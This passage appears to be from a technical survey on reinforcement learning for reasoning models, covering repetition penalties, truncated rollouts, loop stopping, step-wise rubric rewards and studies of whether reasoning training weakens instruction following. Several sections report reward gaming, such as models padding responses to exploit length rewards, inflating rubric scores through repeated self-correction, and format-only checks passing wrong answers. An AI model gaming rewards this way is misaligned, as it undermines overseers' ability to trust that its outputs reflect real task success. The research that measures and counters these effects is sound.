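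where V(s_t) is the total that PPO's second network predicts at that point.

Suppose a response has 3,000 good tokens followed by 1,000 repeated ones, and each repeated token gets a penalty of one unit. The table shows the total penalty assigned to two of the response's tokens before subtracting V.

| Discount factor | 500 tokens before the loop | First token of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
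| 0.999 | 383 | 632 |
| 0.99 | 0.66 | 100 |

Without discounting, good text well before a loop gets the same total reward as the token that starts the loop. The prediction V could correct for this if it already included the loop's penalty, but loops are hard to predict that far ahead. A lower discount factor keeps most of the penalty off the earlier text and concentrates it on the loop.

But with a low factor, the penalty can also miss the decision that led to the loop. In statement loops, a model returns to the same few ideas well before its wording repeats, so the useful place to correct it may be hundreds of tokens before the first penalized token. With a factor of 0.99, almost none of the penalty reaches that far back.

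Yeo and colleagues tested several combinations on Llama-3.1-8B after SFT on long reasoning traces. The table gives accuracy in percent. TheoremQA and MMLU-Pro cover science and other academic subjects as well as mathematics.

| Discount for correctness | Discount for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
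| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

With the correctness reward undiscounted, a mild discount factor of 0.999 on the penalty gave the best result on three of the four tests. A stronger discount, 0.99, did worse than no discount on three of them. These differences are only a few points, and the table has no repetition rates, so this is only weak evidence for local penalties. Yeo and colleagues observed that the penalty worked better when applied to the repeated tokens than as a single deduction for the whole response, but they give no figures for this.

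Discounting the correctness reward did much more harm. In a 4,000-token solution, a discount factor of 0.999 leaves the first token about 2 percent of the reward for the final answer, and 0.99 leaves it almost nothing. The model then began to abandon approaches that did not lead to an answer quickly, and with both factors at 0.99 it scored below the SFT model on all four tests. A local penalty therefore works only if the algorithm can treat it separately from the reward for the answer. Standard GRPO cannot do this because it computes one advantage for the whole rollout.

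The penalty also has to exceed the reward gained by repeating. Under the Cosine Reward that Yeo and colleagues used, a wrong answer gains 3.54 points by growing from half of the length limit to three quarters. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, that is about 0.0009 points per added token. Without discounting, padding still increases the total reward if the penalty per token is smaller than this. For a model that is right half the time, the break-even penalty falls to about 0.0004, which is consistent with the researchers' observation that low training accuracy required a stronger penalty. A fixed penalty may be too weak early in training and needlessly strict later, so they suggest adjusting it during the run.

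### What to do with truncated rollouts

A length limit already discourages endless loops, but some truncated rollouts contain sound reasoning that merely needed more space. DAPO, the 2025 training recipe, offers two ways to avoid punishing them too harshly. Overlong filtering leaves truncated rollouts out of the update altogether. A graded length penalty instead adds the following amount to the reward of a response of L tokens:

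$$R_{length}(L) = \begin{cases} 0 & L \le L_{max} - B \\ \dfrac{(L_{max} - B) - L}{B} & L_{max} - B < L \le L_{max} \\ -1 & L > L_{max} \end{cases}$$

B is the length of the buffer just before the limit L_max. With a limit of 20,480 tokens and a buffer of 4,096, a response of 16,384 tokens loses nothing, one of 18,432 loses half a point, and one that exceeds the limit loses a full point. This gives the policy an incentive to finish before the hard limit. Because the penalty depends only on length, it lowers the reward for a sound proof that runs into the buffer but not for a repetitive response that ends before it.

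In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried overlong filtering while training a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft mathematics model that can run Python code as it reasons. Filtering brought no benefit and increased the share of overlong rollouts. They suggest that many of these rollouts were repetitive and that, without negative feedback, training did not discourage them. They went back to counting truncated rollouts as failures, which gives a truncated rollout a negative advantage whenever another rollout in its group succeeds.

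Filtering out truncated rollouts can encourage length even if no rollout loops. Suppose a model can approach a problem in a short or a long way. The short way is right 40 percent of the time and wrong 60 percent. The long way is right 30 percent of the time, wrong 10 percent, and truncated the other 60 percent. If truncated rollouts count as failures, the short way succeeds more often, by 40 percent to 30. With filtering, only completed rollouts count, so the long way appears to succeed 75 percent of the time.

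Cui and colleagues reduced degeneration by excluding overlong rollouts from on-policy distillation, seemingly contradicting this. The results probably differ because the training signals differ. In their collapsed run, the teacher's token probabilities favoured looping responses, so excluding those responses kept training from encouraging loops. A verifier that gives no credit to truncated answers already discourages loops, and excluding overlong rollouts removes that effect.

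Counting truncated rollouts as failures seems to have worked well in the Microsoft run. In the first stage, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the share of overlong rollouts rose above 10 percent several times. Shang and colleagues kept the limit unchanged, and the share fell again within a few steps. After 300 steps, the share had settled at around 10 percent and accuracy had stopped improving, so they raised the limit to about 12,000 tokens. Average rollout length then grew from about 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, and accuracy rose.

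The MiroMind training also starts with a low limit on response length and raises it once responses stop getting longer. This partly addresses DAPO's objection, because sound solutions that are too long for one stage can fit in the next, but the policy still gets negative feedback for them until the limit rises. Shang and colleagues give no figures for the filtered run or for how many truncated rollouts were repetitive, so their explanation of why filtering failed is still a hypothesis.

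### Stopping a loop during generation

Another option is to end a looping rollout before it reaches the limit. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a 456-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax. According to an online summary of the report, titled *MiniMax M1*, the training software stops generating once 3,000 consecutive tokens have each had a probability above 0.99, to cut off loops and keep the gradients stable.

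The rule relies on the model becoming nearly certain of each token during a loop, so it needs no list of repeated phrases. It should rarely stop ordinary text. Even if 99 percent of tokens in normal writing were that predictable, the chance of 3,000 in a row would be below one in a trillion, assuming the tokens are independent. An exception is copying a long file word for word, which could trigger the rule.

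The same strictness makes the rule miss some loops, because a single less certain token resets the count. A model that endlessly tries N = 41, then 42, then 43 may become briefly less certain at each new number and never trigger the rule. The rule will also miss a model that keeps rewording the same doubt.

Stopping a loop early saves a lot of computation when the length limit is high. Shang and colleagues list maximum lengths of 40,000 to 80,000 tokens for MiniMax's training. With a limit of 40,000, a loop that starts at token 5,000 would end at about 8,000 instead of running to the limit. Stopping it can also improve the update. Suppose a batch contains fifteen ordinary rollouts of 2,000 tokens and one loop of 40,000, and the algorithm averages its loss over all tokens, as DAPO does. Ending the loop at 8,000 tokens reduces its share of the batch's tokens from 57 percent to 21 percent and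 gives each ordinary token 1.8 times as much weight.

*x1* (2026), a paper on models that adapt the language of their reasoning, uses a much stricter rule, but at inference rather than in training. The software stops generation as soon as the last block of text, of a fixed size, also appears somewhere in the text before it. With a block of 200 characters, it would stop a repeating 60-character sentence after 440 characters. It would also stop a model that copies out a 200-character formula a second time to check it. Such a mistake spoils one answer at inference, but in training it would also turn a sound rollout into a failure and teach the policy to avoid that kind of check.

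### Scoring each step

Looping can also come from a reward that gives credit for visible effort. Rubrics as Rewards (RaR) uses a language model to check a response against a list of criteria and combines the results into one score. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao et al., 2026) argues that such scores favour rechecking and self-correction, so a model can raise its score by doing more of both without improving its answer.

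They also measured how often a single score for a whole response rewards the wrong text. A judge examined the reasoning steps in 1,000 responses from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In responses with a correct final answer, 18.2 percent of the steps were wrong, and in responses with a wrong final answer, 49.9 percent were right. If the advantage depends only on the final answer, training reinforces those wrong steps and discourages those right ones.

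Their alternative, called SRaR, scores each step. The prompt tells the policy to divide its solution into numbered steps. A rubric for each problem lists useful reasoning steps, common errors and optional extras such as an especially elegant method. For every item, a judge model decides whether the response meets the description and which step it belongs to. Useful steps share a budget of 0.8 points, errors share −1 and extras share 1, so a longer list doesn't increase the total. The tokens of step k in rollout i then have the advantage

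$$A_{i,k} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} + \frac{d_{i,k} - \text{mean}(d_k)}{\text{std}(d_k)}$$

where r_i is mostly a reward for the correct answer, with a small part for format, and d_{i,k} is the total rubric credit for step k. The second mean and standard deviation cover the same step in the other rollouts to the prompt.

Suppose a rubric has four useful steps worth 0.2 points each and two errors worth −0.5 each. Step 2 earns credit for one useful step in each of three rollouts, but in the third it also contains one of the errors. The credits are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.3, which become 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. Only the tokens of step 2 receive these amounts, so the third rollout's error doesn't lower the scores of its other steps. If all three rollouts had earned equal credit for step 2, the second term would be zero.

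This should weaken the incentive to loop, because credit for a useful step goes to that step and no longer raises the probability of everything written after it. The formula doesn't support Xie and colleagues' further claim that no rollout can raise its overall advantage by gaming the rubric, because the rubric term is part of the advantage. In a group of eight, the only step to earn credit gets 2.65 from the rubric term, more than most correct answers get from the first term. Keeping the two terms separate made little difference to accuracy. The full method averaged 72.53 percent on six mathematics tests, and a version that merged the terms averaged 72.06 percent.

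Scoring steps requires a judge model to read every rollout, and Xie and colleagues needed GPT-5 to write rubrics for 16,000 problems. When human annotators and the judge both assigned an item to a specific step, they chose the same step 80.7 percent of the time, so a fair amount of credit probably goes to the wrong steps. The method also needs solutions with clearly marked steps, and it depends on comparing each step across rollouts. Without that comparison, average accuracy fell to 56.76 percent, and the model ended up writing its whole solution as a single step.

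### Why the looping rates are hard to compare

Xie and colleagues measured looping in 960 responses to AIME 2025 problems, 32 for each problem. They counted a response as looping if it had more than 20 self-correction phrases, more than one heading for step 1, any other repeated step heading, or more than 10 percent duplicate paragraphs.

| Model | Self-correction phrases per response | Looping (%) | Accuracy when not looping (%) | Accuracy when looping (%) |
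|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 0.9 | 56.8 | 16.1 | 25.9 |
| RaR | 25.4 | 48.1 | 53.4 | 24.2 |
| SRaR | 14.8 | 26.5 | 52.8 | 42.5 |

RaR slightly reduced the share of responses counted as looping and SRaR halved it, but the original model and the RaR model met the definition in different ways. The original model averaged only 0.9 self-correction phrases per response. At most 4.3 percent of its responses could therefore have exceeded the threshold of 20, and only if every phrase had been in a response with exactly 21 of them. So at least 52 percent of its responses met one of the criteria for repeated headings or duplicate paragraphs.

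The RaR model averaged 25.4 self-correction phrases, so its looping consisted largely of revising its work. Training may have removed one kind of repetition and added another. Separate rates for the four criteria would show how much of each, which the combined rate cannot show.

The definition of looping also covers some behaviour that may be harmless or useful. The original model's looping responses were more accurate than its other responses, perhaps because some of them restarted a failed solution and got it right. SRaR's looping responses were still 42.5 percent accurate, which Xie and colleagues interpret as a sign of productive reflection.

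The comparison between RaR and SRaR is sounder because both models trained on the same rubrics with the same judge. On the 20% of Olympiad Bench problems that drew the longest responses from the original model, SRaR averaged 3,645 tokens per response, compared with 5,933 for RaR, and its accuracy was 13.4 points higher. On one AIME problem, RaR used 34 revision phrases in about 31,000 characters and never gave an answer, while SRaR solved it in four steps and 6,640 characters.

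However, Xie and colleagues themselves blame the RaR reward for looping. They give no looping rates for models trained with ordinary GRPO or DAPO, so SRaR may mainly remove looping that RaR's rubric score caused. Their training curves for a 32-billion-parameter model show longer responses under both rubric methods than under DAPO, which is consistent with this explanation.

All three rates also come from sampling with a presence penalty of 1.5, which lowers the score of every token that has already occurred. Without the penalty, the rates could be quite different, and they might not all change by the same amount.

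### The case for a simple reward

Shang and colleagues argue against adding rules like these to the reward. They expect reinforcement learning to produce intermediate behaviour too varied for hand-written rules to judge, so they think such rules would introduce bias, penalise useful behaviour and encourage reward hacking. They also argue that penalising mistakes early in training can discourage a model from exploring. They reward only the final answer and improve the quality of the training text by choosing which rollouts the model learns from.

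For each problem, they generate 32 rollouts and use 16. They pick half of the wrong ones at random, so that the policy still sees many kinds of failure. Half of the correct ones also stay, but those with fewer problems have a better chance of selection. The score for problems is

$$p = p_{err} + p_{format}$$

where p_err is the share of code calls that produced errors. A rollout with no answer block has a p_format of 1. Otherwise, p_format is the number of answer blocks beyond the first, divided by the number of turns, up to a maximum of 1. A correct rollout with four turns and three answer blocks has a p_format of 0.5, for example. The chance of selection is inversely proportional to p, so a rollout with a score of 0.25 is three times as likely to stay as one with 0.75.

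This disfavors the kind of repeated answer that filled the *ROSS* responses, without changing any reward. It reduced code errors in correct rollouts, shortened responses and raised accuracy compared with ordinary GRPO. Shang and colleagues did not measure its effect on repetition.

They then tried to extend the selection to repetition in general, by giving correct rollouts with repeated n-grams a lower chance of being selected. This hurt both response length and reasoning scores. They found that some of the repetition their detector had flagged was useful, such as two similar code calls with different inputs that checked a result. The experiment shows that a crude detector can do harm, but it didn't test a penalty in the reward. Their own method also depends on hand-written rules, which it applies when selecting rollouts rather than in the reward. A rollout without any code calls has a p_err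 of 0.5, so adding one trivial call that runs without errors would improve its chance of selection.

The results of Yeo and colleagues partly support this argument and partly count against it. Their model repeated itself in response to their length reward, so they needed a second rule, a repetition penalty, to repair the effects of the first. But their run with a plain reward for correct answers also failed, so a simple reward is evidently not always enough. The MiroMind run, in which a penalty steadied the training of a 7-billion-parameter model, also suggests this.

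The starting models may explain part of the disagreement. The MiroMind team and Yeo and colleagues started with models they had fine-tuned on long reasoning traces, which contain many of the backward steps that lead to loops. Shang and colleagues deliberately left reasoning out of their SFT, and their model's first responses averaged only about 1,000 tokens. A model that starts with short answers has less repetition to suppress, and a tight limit may be enough to control it. No experiment has yet tested both rewards on both kinds of starting model.

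The simple reward did not keep training stable indefinitely either. The Microsoft model reached its highest accuracy at step 510, and with further training both the policy and its reward collapsed. Shang and colleagues tried a higher sampling temperature, a higher length limit, more code calls, looser clipping and a reset of the optimizer, but none helped. They suspect that the model had reached the limit of what it could learn. They do not describe the text it produced after the collapse, so it is unclear whether a repetition penalty would have helped.

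A penalty for repeated tokens can also discourage the policy from following the prompt. If a user asks for a poem with a refrain, or for ten product descriptions that all end in the same sentence, every required copy after the first reduces the reward. This conflict rarely arises on mathematics problems, so accuracy on them would not reveal it. A developer who adds such a penalty to training on general requests would need to exempt repetition that the user requested, or the policy may learn to omit it.

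## Why training on reasoning tasks weakens instruction following

A verifier that checks only the mathematics neither rewards nor penalizes a model for following a request to answer in French, so only measurement can show whether training with it weakens instruction following. Several studies conclude that reasoning training does weaken it, but much of their evidence comes from models that learned to reason by SFT or from ordinary models prompted to reason before answering. The few experiments that isolate reinforcement learning give more mixed results.

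### How to measure instruction following

The usual method relies on constraints that a program can check. IFEval has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. Suppose a prompt has n constraints, and I(C_i) is 1 if the response meets constraint i and 0 otherwise. Two scores are common:

$$\text{soft accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(C_i), \qquad \text{hard accuracy} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} I(C_i)$$

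Soft accuracy is the share of a prompt's constraints that the response meets. Hard accuracy is 1 if the response meets all of them and 0 otherwise, so its average over a test is the share of prompts whose responses meet every constraint.

The prompt "What is 17 × 24? Answer in French, use at most ten words, and end with 'merci'" sets three constraints. The response "Le produit est 408" meets the constraints on language and length but lacks the required ending, so its soft accuracy is 2/3 and its hard accuracy is 0. Neither score depends on whether the mathematics is correct, so the wrong answer "Le produit est 418, merci" would get full marks on both.

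Hard accuracy falls as prompts gain constraints, even if the model follows each one just as well. A model that meets any single constraint 80 percent of the time will meet all three in a prompt only 51 percent of the time, if the constraints are independent. A fair comparison before and after training therefore needs the same prompts and the same scoring method.

### Reasoning models on constrained mathematics problems

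*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a benchmark that adds constraints to mathematics problems. Its 420 prompts are split equally between those with one, two and three constraints. The 15 types of constraint cover the response's length, language, keywords, format, and required opening or ending. The problems range from primary-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to competition problems (AIME).

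None of the 23 reasoning models tested did well. The best, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on 50.7 percent of the prompts, with a soft accuracy of 67.1 percent. Larger models were not always better. R1-Distill-Llama-70B had a hard accuracy of 41.4 percent, below Qwen3-4B's 44.0 percent. Compliance was much lower on hard problems. Qwen3-32B met every constraint on 73 percent of GSM8K prompts but only 18 percent of AIME prompts. Some AIME failures may be loops or other truncated responses, which cannot contain a required ending.

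Qwen3-14B mostly missed individual constraints rather than ignoring whole prompts. On prompts with three constraints, it met 76.9 percent of the constraints (soft accuracy) and met all three on 47.9 percent of the prompts (hard accuracy). That hard accuracy is close to the 45 percent expected if it missed constraints independently of one another, and far below the 76.9 percent expected if it followed some prompts completely and ignored the rest.

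Fu and colleagues argue that models often sacrifice correctness for compliance with instructions, or the reverse. In the four models they examined, fewer responses were both correct and compliant than were only one of the two. But low scores on both measures can produce this pattern without any trade-off. For example, R1-Distill-Llama-8B was correct on 36.4 percent of the prompts and fully compliant on 22.1 percent. If correctness and compliance were independent, 8 percent of its responses would be both correct and compliant, 28 percent only correct and 14 percent only compliant.

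Adding constraints to the same problems made 21 of the 23 models less accurate, which is better evidence of a trade-off. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's accuracy, for example, fell from 67.1 to 51.0 percent. This shows that constraints make problems harder for these models, but it doesn't show that learning to solve problems made them worse at following constraints.

### SFT and reinforcement learning compared

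Instruction following can drop sharply when developers turn an instruction-tuned model into a reasoning model. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct met every constraint on 90.4 percent of IFEval prompts, while R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a reasoning model made from it, did so on 78.7 percent. In two similar pairs of 32-billion-parameter models, the rate fell from about 80 percent to below 60 percent. However, Fu and colleagues list all three reasoning models as trained by supervised fine-tuning alone, so reinforcement learning cannot have caused these drops.

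They also ran controlled experiments on four Qwen2.5 base models. For SFT, they used 18,000 correct reasoning traces from QwQ-32B. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO on mathematics problems and rewarded correct answers. One variant added 0.1 points to the reward for writing the special tokens that mark the reasoning section. The table gives hard accuracy on MathIF in percent.

| Base model | Before training | SFT | SFT, then GRPO | GRPO only | GRPO with marker reward |
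|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 | 8.1 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

Fu and colleagues see a slight but consistent decline from both kinds of training, but the differences look less consistent as counts of fully compliant responses out of 420. Adding GRPO after SFT changed the count by 0, −1, −3 and +2, while GRPO alone reduced it by 2, 23, 4 and 8. Sampling noise would typically move such a count by about six, so only the fall in Qwen2.5-7B, from 67 to 44, is unlikely to be chance. SFT lowered the same model's count more, to 33.

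These base models also followed few instructions to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much compliance a well-trained assistant would lose. The marker reward restored most of Qwen2.5-7B's compliance, though it checked none of the user's constraints. The model's average accuracy on mathematics tests was 24.8 percent with the marker reward and 28.4 percent without it.

A more recent test found almost no change. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-8B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. They took 16 samples for each of 290 prompts on MathIF and on ReasonIF, which tests whether a model follows constraints on its reasoning text.

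| Test | Measure (%) | Before | After mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathIF | Correct | 35.9 | 47.2 |
| MathIF | Compliant | 25.0 | 25.3 |
| MathIF | Both | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| ReasonIF | Correct | 46.7 | 52.2 |
| ReasonIF | Compliant | 23.9 | 23.5 |
| ReasonIF | Both | 10.9 | 12.6 |

Accuracy rose while compliance stayed the same, and there is no sign of a trade-off within individual responses either. If correctness and compliance were independent, 11.9 percent of the trained model's MathIF responses would be both correct and compliant, which is almost exactly the measured share. Wei and colleagues trained only one model per setting, so another run might have given different results.

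A model's average score on IFEval can rise even as the number of prompts it can follow falls. After training Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, Wei and colleagues found that its average success rate had risen by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts it followed at least once in 32 attempts had fallen by 9.8 points. Suppose a model follows each of ten prompts 40 percent of the time. If training makes it always follow five and never follow the other five, its average rises from 40 to 50 percent, but the share it can follow at all falls from nearly 100 to 50 percent.

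The same thing happened with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and on a second instruction test, IFBench. This resembles the narrowing of answers that reinforcement learning can cause on mathematics problems. Asking again is therefore less likely to help a user. It also affects any later training on instructions, because GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every rollout in a group breaks the constraints.

### Reasoning without any change in training

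Reasoning models are trained differently from ordinary models, and they also write a long chain of thought before answering. To isolate the effect of the reasoning, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, compared the same models' responses with and without a prompt to think step by step. They tested 15 models, including two reasoning versions of other models in the study, on IFEval and ComplexBench. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions whose constraints can depend on one another, so a response that fails one constraint is also marked as failing any that depend on it.

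Prompting models to reason lowered the scores of 12 of the 13 models in the IFEval table and of all the models on ComplexBench. The IFEval losses varied widely. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2 to 59.0 percent, but DeepSeek-V3 fell only from 85.2 to 84.3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 90.6 to 90.2. (These are shares of constraints met, with allowance for small formatting differences, so they are not comparable with hard accuracy.) Each model's parameters were the same with and without the reasoning prompt, so training cannot explain the change in its score.

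Comparisons between ordinary and reasoning models mix the effect of reasoning itself with any effect of training. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3 percent on IFEval, 1.9 points below DeepSeek-V3, but just prompting DeepSeek-V3 to reason lowered its score by 0.9 points. The remaining point could have many causes, since the two models share a base model but were trained differently after that.

Li and colleagues read the responses to find out what had gone wrong. Reasoning helped with tasks such as writing valid JSON (a structured data format) or using a rare letter a set number of times. It hurt when the model planned the content but neglected a simple word limit, or added an explanation or translation that broke a constraint. One prompt asked for an Italian haiku without commas. The poem had none, but the response failed the check because the reasoning before the poem contained commas. Some of the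 measured loss may therefore come from checking the reasoning, as well as the answer, against the constraints.

They tested four remedies. The first puts worked examples of compliant responses in the prompt. In the second, the model reviews its response and revises it if necessary. In the third, the model decides from the instruction whether to reason, and in the fourth, a separately trained classifier decides. The table shows IFEval scores in percent.

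| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Examples | Review | Model decides | Classifier decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.6 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 35.9 | 31.6 | 20.1 | 26.6 | 32.7 | 34.8 |

Having models review their first response, which requires generating a second, worked well for capable models on IFEval but made some weak models worse. On ComplexBench, it lowered most models' scores. When models decided for themselves whether to reason, they tended to do so too often. The Llama model's score did not change, presumably because the model almost always reasoned.

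The classifier gave the most consistent improvement over always reasoning, with higher IFEval scores for 11 of the 13 models. Li and colleagues had to train a separate classifier for each model, using half of the test prompts to teach it when reasoning helped. For 10 of the 13 models, IFEval scores were still lower with the classifier than with no reasoning. On simple instructions, most of the classifier's benefit apparently comes from switching off reasoning, which a developer could do without a classifier. But switching off reasoning is unattractive when a prompt combines constraints with a difficult mathematics problem.

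### Instructions about the reasoning itself

A user may also want to control the chain of thought, for instance to read it in their own language, limit its cost or check it with a program. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow such instructions, using 300 mathematics, science and common-sense questions, each with one instruction about the reasoning. The instructions asked for a particular language, a word limit, a closing disclaimer, JSON format, capital letters only, or no commas.

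Six open reasoning models followed these instructions in their chain of thought 15.6 percent of the time on average. When Kwon and colleagues applied the same instructions to reasoning written in the main response, the average was 57.3 percent. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking did best in both settings, with 25.0 and 78.7 percent. No model wrote its chain of thought entirely in capitals or in JSON.

Even these low scores include some responses that would have complied without the instruction. Every model followed at least 27 percent of the language instructions, but 14 of the 52 asked for English, so a model that always reasoned in English would also score 27 percent. The word limits came from the shortest fifth of responses that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote without any limit, so that model would meet about 20 percent of the limits even if it ignored them.

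Telling models that their reasoning had broken the instruction and letting them try again raised compliance by an average of 16.6 percentage points, but all six models stayed below 45 percent. The gain is partly an artefact, because models often met the word limit simply by reasoning more briefly the second time, and because responses that had already complied kept their score, so the total could only rise.

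Fine-tuning on reasoning that follows instructions also improved compliance, but it reduced accuracy. Kwon and colleagues rewrote reasoning traces from GPT-OSS-20B to follow the instructions, using simple rules for four types of instruction and GPT-4o for languages and word limits. Supervised fine-tuning on 238 examples raised the model's compliance from 11 to 27 percent and lowered its accuracy from 77 to 73 percent. Training on another 715 examples raised compliance to 44 percent and lowered accuracy to 68 percent. The researchers attribute the loss of accuracy to overfitting, because the training prompts differed from the test questions.

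They suggest that models ignore these instructions because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives little weight to the reasoning text. This is a conjecture, since they did not test any model both before and after such training.

### Rewards that do not check the request

If the reward does not depend on whether the model follows an instruction, it creates no incentive to preserve compliance. The same can happen even when the training prompts contain an instruction. If every prompt asks for the same answer format, a policy that always uses that format gets the same reward as one that chooses its format based on the prompt, so the reward cannot train the model to base its format on the prompt.

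Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained two versions of the model by GRPO on primary-school mathematics for 100 steps. For one version, the prompt asked for the final answer in a formatted box and the reward accepted only boxed answers. For the other, the answer had to follow four hash signs. They then tested both versions on 1,319 new problems under each of the two format requests.

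Before training, when asked to put an answer after the hash signs, the model did so in 95.5 percent of responses. The table shows how this rate changed in five runs with the boxed format, each with a different random seed.

| Run | Hash format used when requested, after boxed training (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1 |
| 2 | 25.6 |
| 3 | 98.0 |
| 4 | 59.5 |
| 5 | 21.1 |

In the four runs that got worse, nearly every response that didn't use the hash format used a box instead. These runs also got worse with two other wordings of the request. The models trained on the hash format used it at least 99.7 percent of the time, so additional training alone did not cause the failure.

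Training on boxes made the models worse at using the hash format when asked, but models trained on the hash format still used a box when asked in at least 99.5 percent of responses. This is probably because Qwen models already favour boxes, and training on boxes strengthens that tendency. The effect also depends on the model and the formats. OLMo-2, an open model, already followed requests for two structured data formats more than 97 percent of the time, and training it on one or the other made a difference of less than one percentage point.

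This was mostly a failure to report the answer as requested. When an automatic reader accepted either format, the two versions were almost equally accurate on these problems. A program looking for hash signs would miss the answer, though a person would still find it in the box. On harder mathematics, a hash-trained model had the opposite problem: it used the requested format but gave the wrong value. In 67 of 500 responses, the box contained the correct answer and the text after the hash signs did not. A check for the format alone would pass all 67, including one that derived −50 and then reported 50.

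Chang and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can cause a model to ignore an instruction it used to follow, but their result is limited to a conflict between two answer formats, and the size of the effect varied greatly between runs. None of these studies shows that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks weakens instruction following in general. Wei and colleagues found that compliance was nearly unchanged, which is evidence against a large general effect.

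On ReasonIF, DeepSeek-R1 never reasoned in JSON or capital letters when asked, but it followed every instruction about the language of its reasoning. Its developers had rewarded it for keeping its chain of thought in the target language. This fits the idea that models keep or acquire the kinds of compliance that their training rewards, although R1's other training may also have contributed.

Learning to reason does not have to make a model worse at following instructions, and training that combines the two can improve both. *ImpRIF* (2026) describes SFT and reinforcement learning on complex instructions that require implicit reasoning. Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters trained this way improved on five instruction-following benchmarks and on mathematics tests.

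### Distance between the instruction and the answer

A long chain of thought can put thousands of tokens between a constraint in the prompt and the answer that has to meet it. Fu and colleagues found lower compliance in responses with longer reasoning in all three models they analysed this way. But problem difficulty could explain this, because harder problems lead to longer reasoning and may also reduce compliance for other reasons.

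ReasonIF supports that alternative. Across its five question sources, models followed instructions about their reasoning more often where they were more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.78. The correlation remained positive after Kwon and colleagues controlled for reasoning length. Its exact size is uncertain because there are only five sources per model.

Experiments that vary the length of reasoning partly avoid this problem. Fu and colleagues made R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B reason for longer by adding "Wait" each time it would have stopped. On the GSM8K prompts, soft accuracy fell steadily as they increased the number of extensions from two to eight. The problems were the same at every length, so difficulty cannot explain the fall. But forcing the model to continue after it has found an answer is unlike ordinary long reasoning, and may lead it to change or embellish a response that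 already followed the instructions.

They also continued training the same model by reinforcement learning with different limits on rollout length. Rollouts over the limit received no reward, so the model learned to reason more briefly when the limit was lower.

| Rollout limit | Hard accuracy (%) | Soft accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on mathematics tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.1 | 36.6 | 36.1 |
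| 1,000 tokens | 19.1 | 39.9 | 28.7 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4 | 36.8 | 36.3 |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.9 | 35.9 | 40.0 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3 | 34.1 | 39.8 |

Reinforcement learning improved compliance at the lowest limit and reduced it at the highest, although the reward was the same. This suggests that the length of reasoning it encourages matters more than reinforcement learning itself. The difference in hard accuracy between the two extremes is only 20 prompts out of 420, from one run each, so the trend needs replication. The model also did much worse at mathematics when its reasoning was kept short.

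If distance causes the failure, restating the constraint just before the answer should help. Fu and colleagues did this by adding "Wait" and a copy of the constraint at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy rose from 43.8 to 59.3 percent, a gain of 65 prompts. Its correctness fell from 70.0 to 63.8 percent. For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, hard accuracy rose from 17.1 to 21.7 percent and correctness fell from 31.7 to 22.4 percent.

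The improvement fits the distance explanation, but a reminder also adds emphasis. The researchers would have to compare the reminder with stating the constraint twice in the original prompt to separate the two effects. Correctness may have fallen partly because the extra text interrupted a finished solution.

Li and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's attention. They used GPT-4o to find the words in each prompt that express a constraint, then averaged the attention that the model paid to them while writing its answer:

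$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_{t,j}$$

Here C is the set of constraint tokens, and a_{t,j} is the attention from step t of the response to token j, averaged over the network's layers and attention heads. In two models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, attention to the constraint tokens was usually lower after reasoning than without it. It fell further when reasoning had made compliance worse, especially in the early and middle layers.

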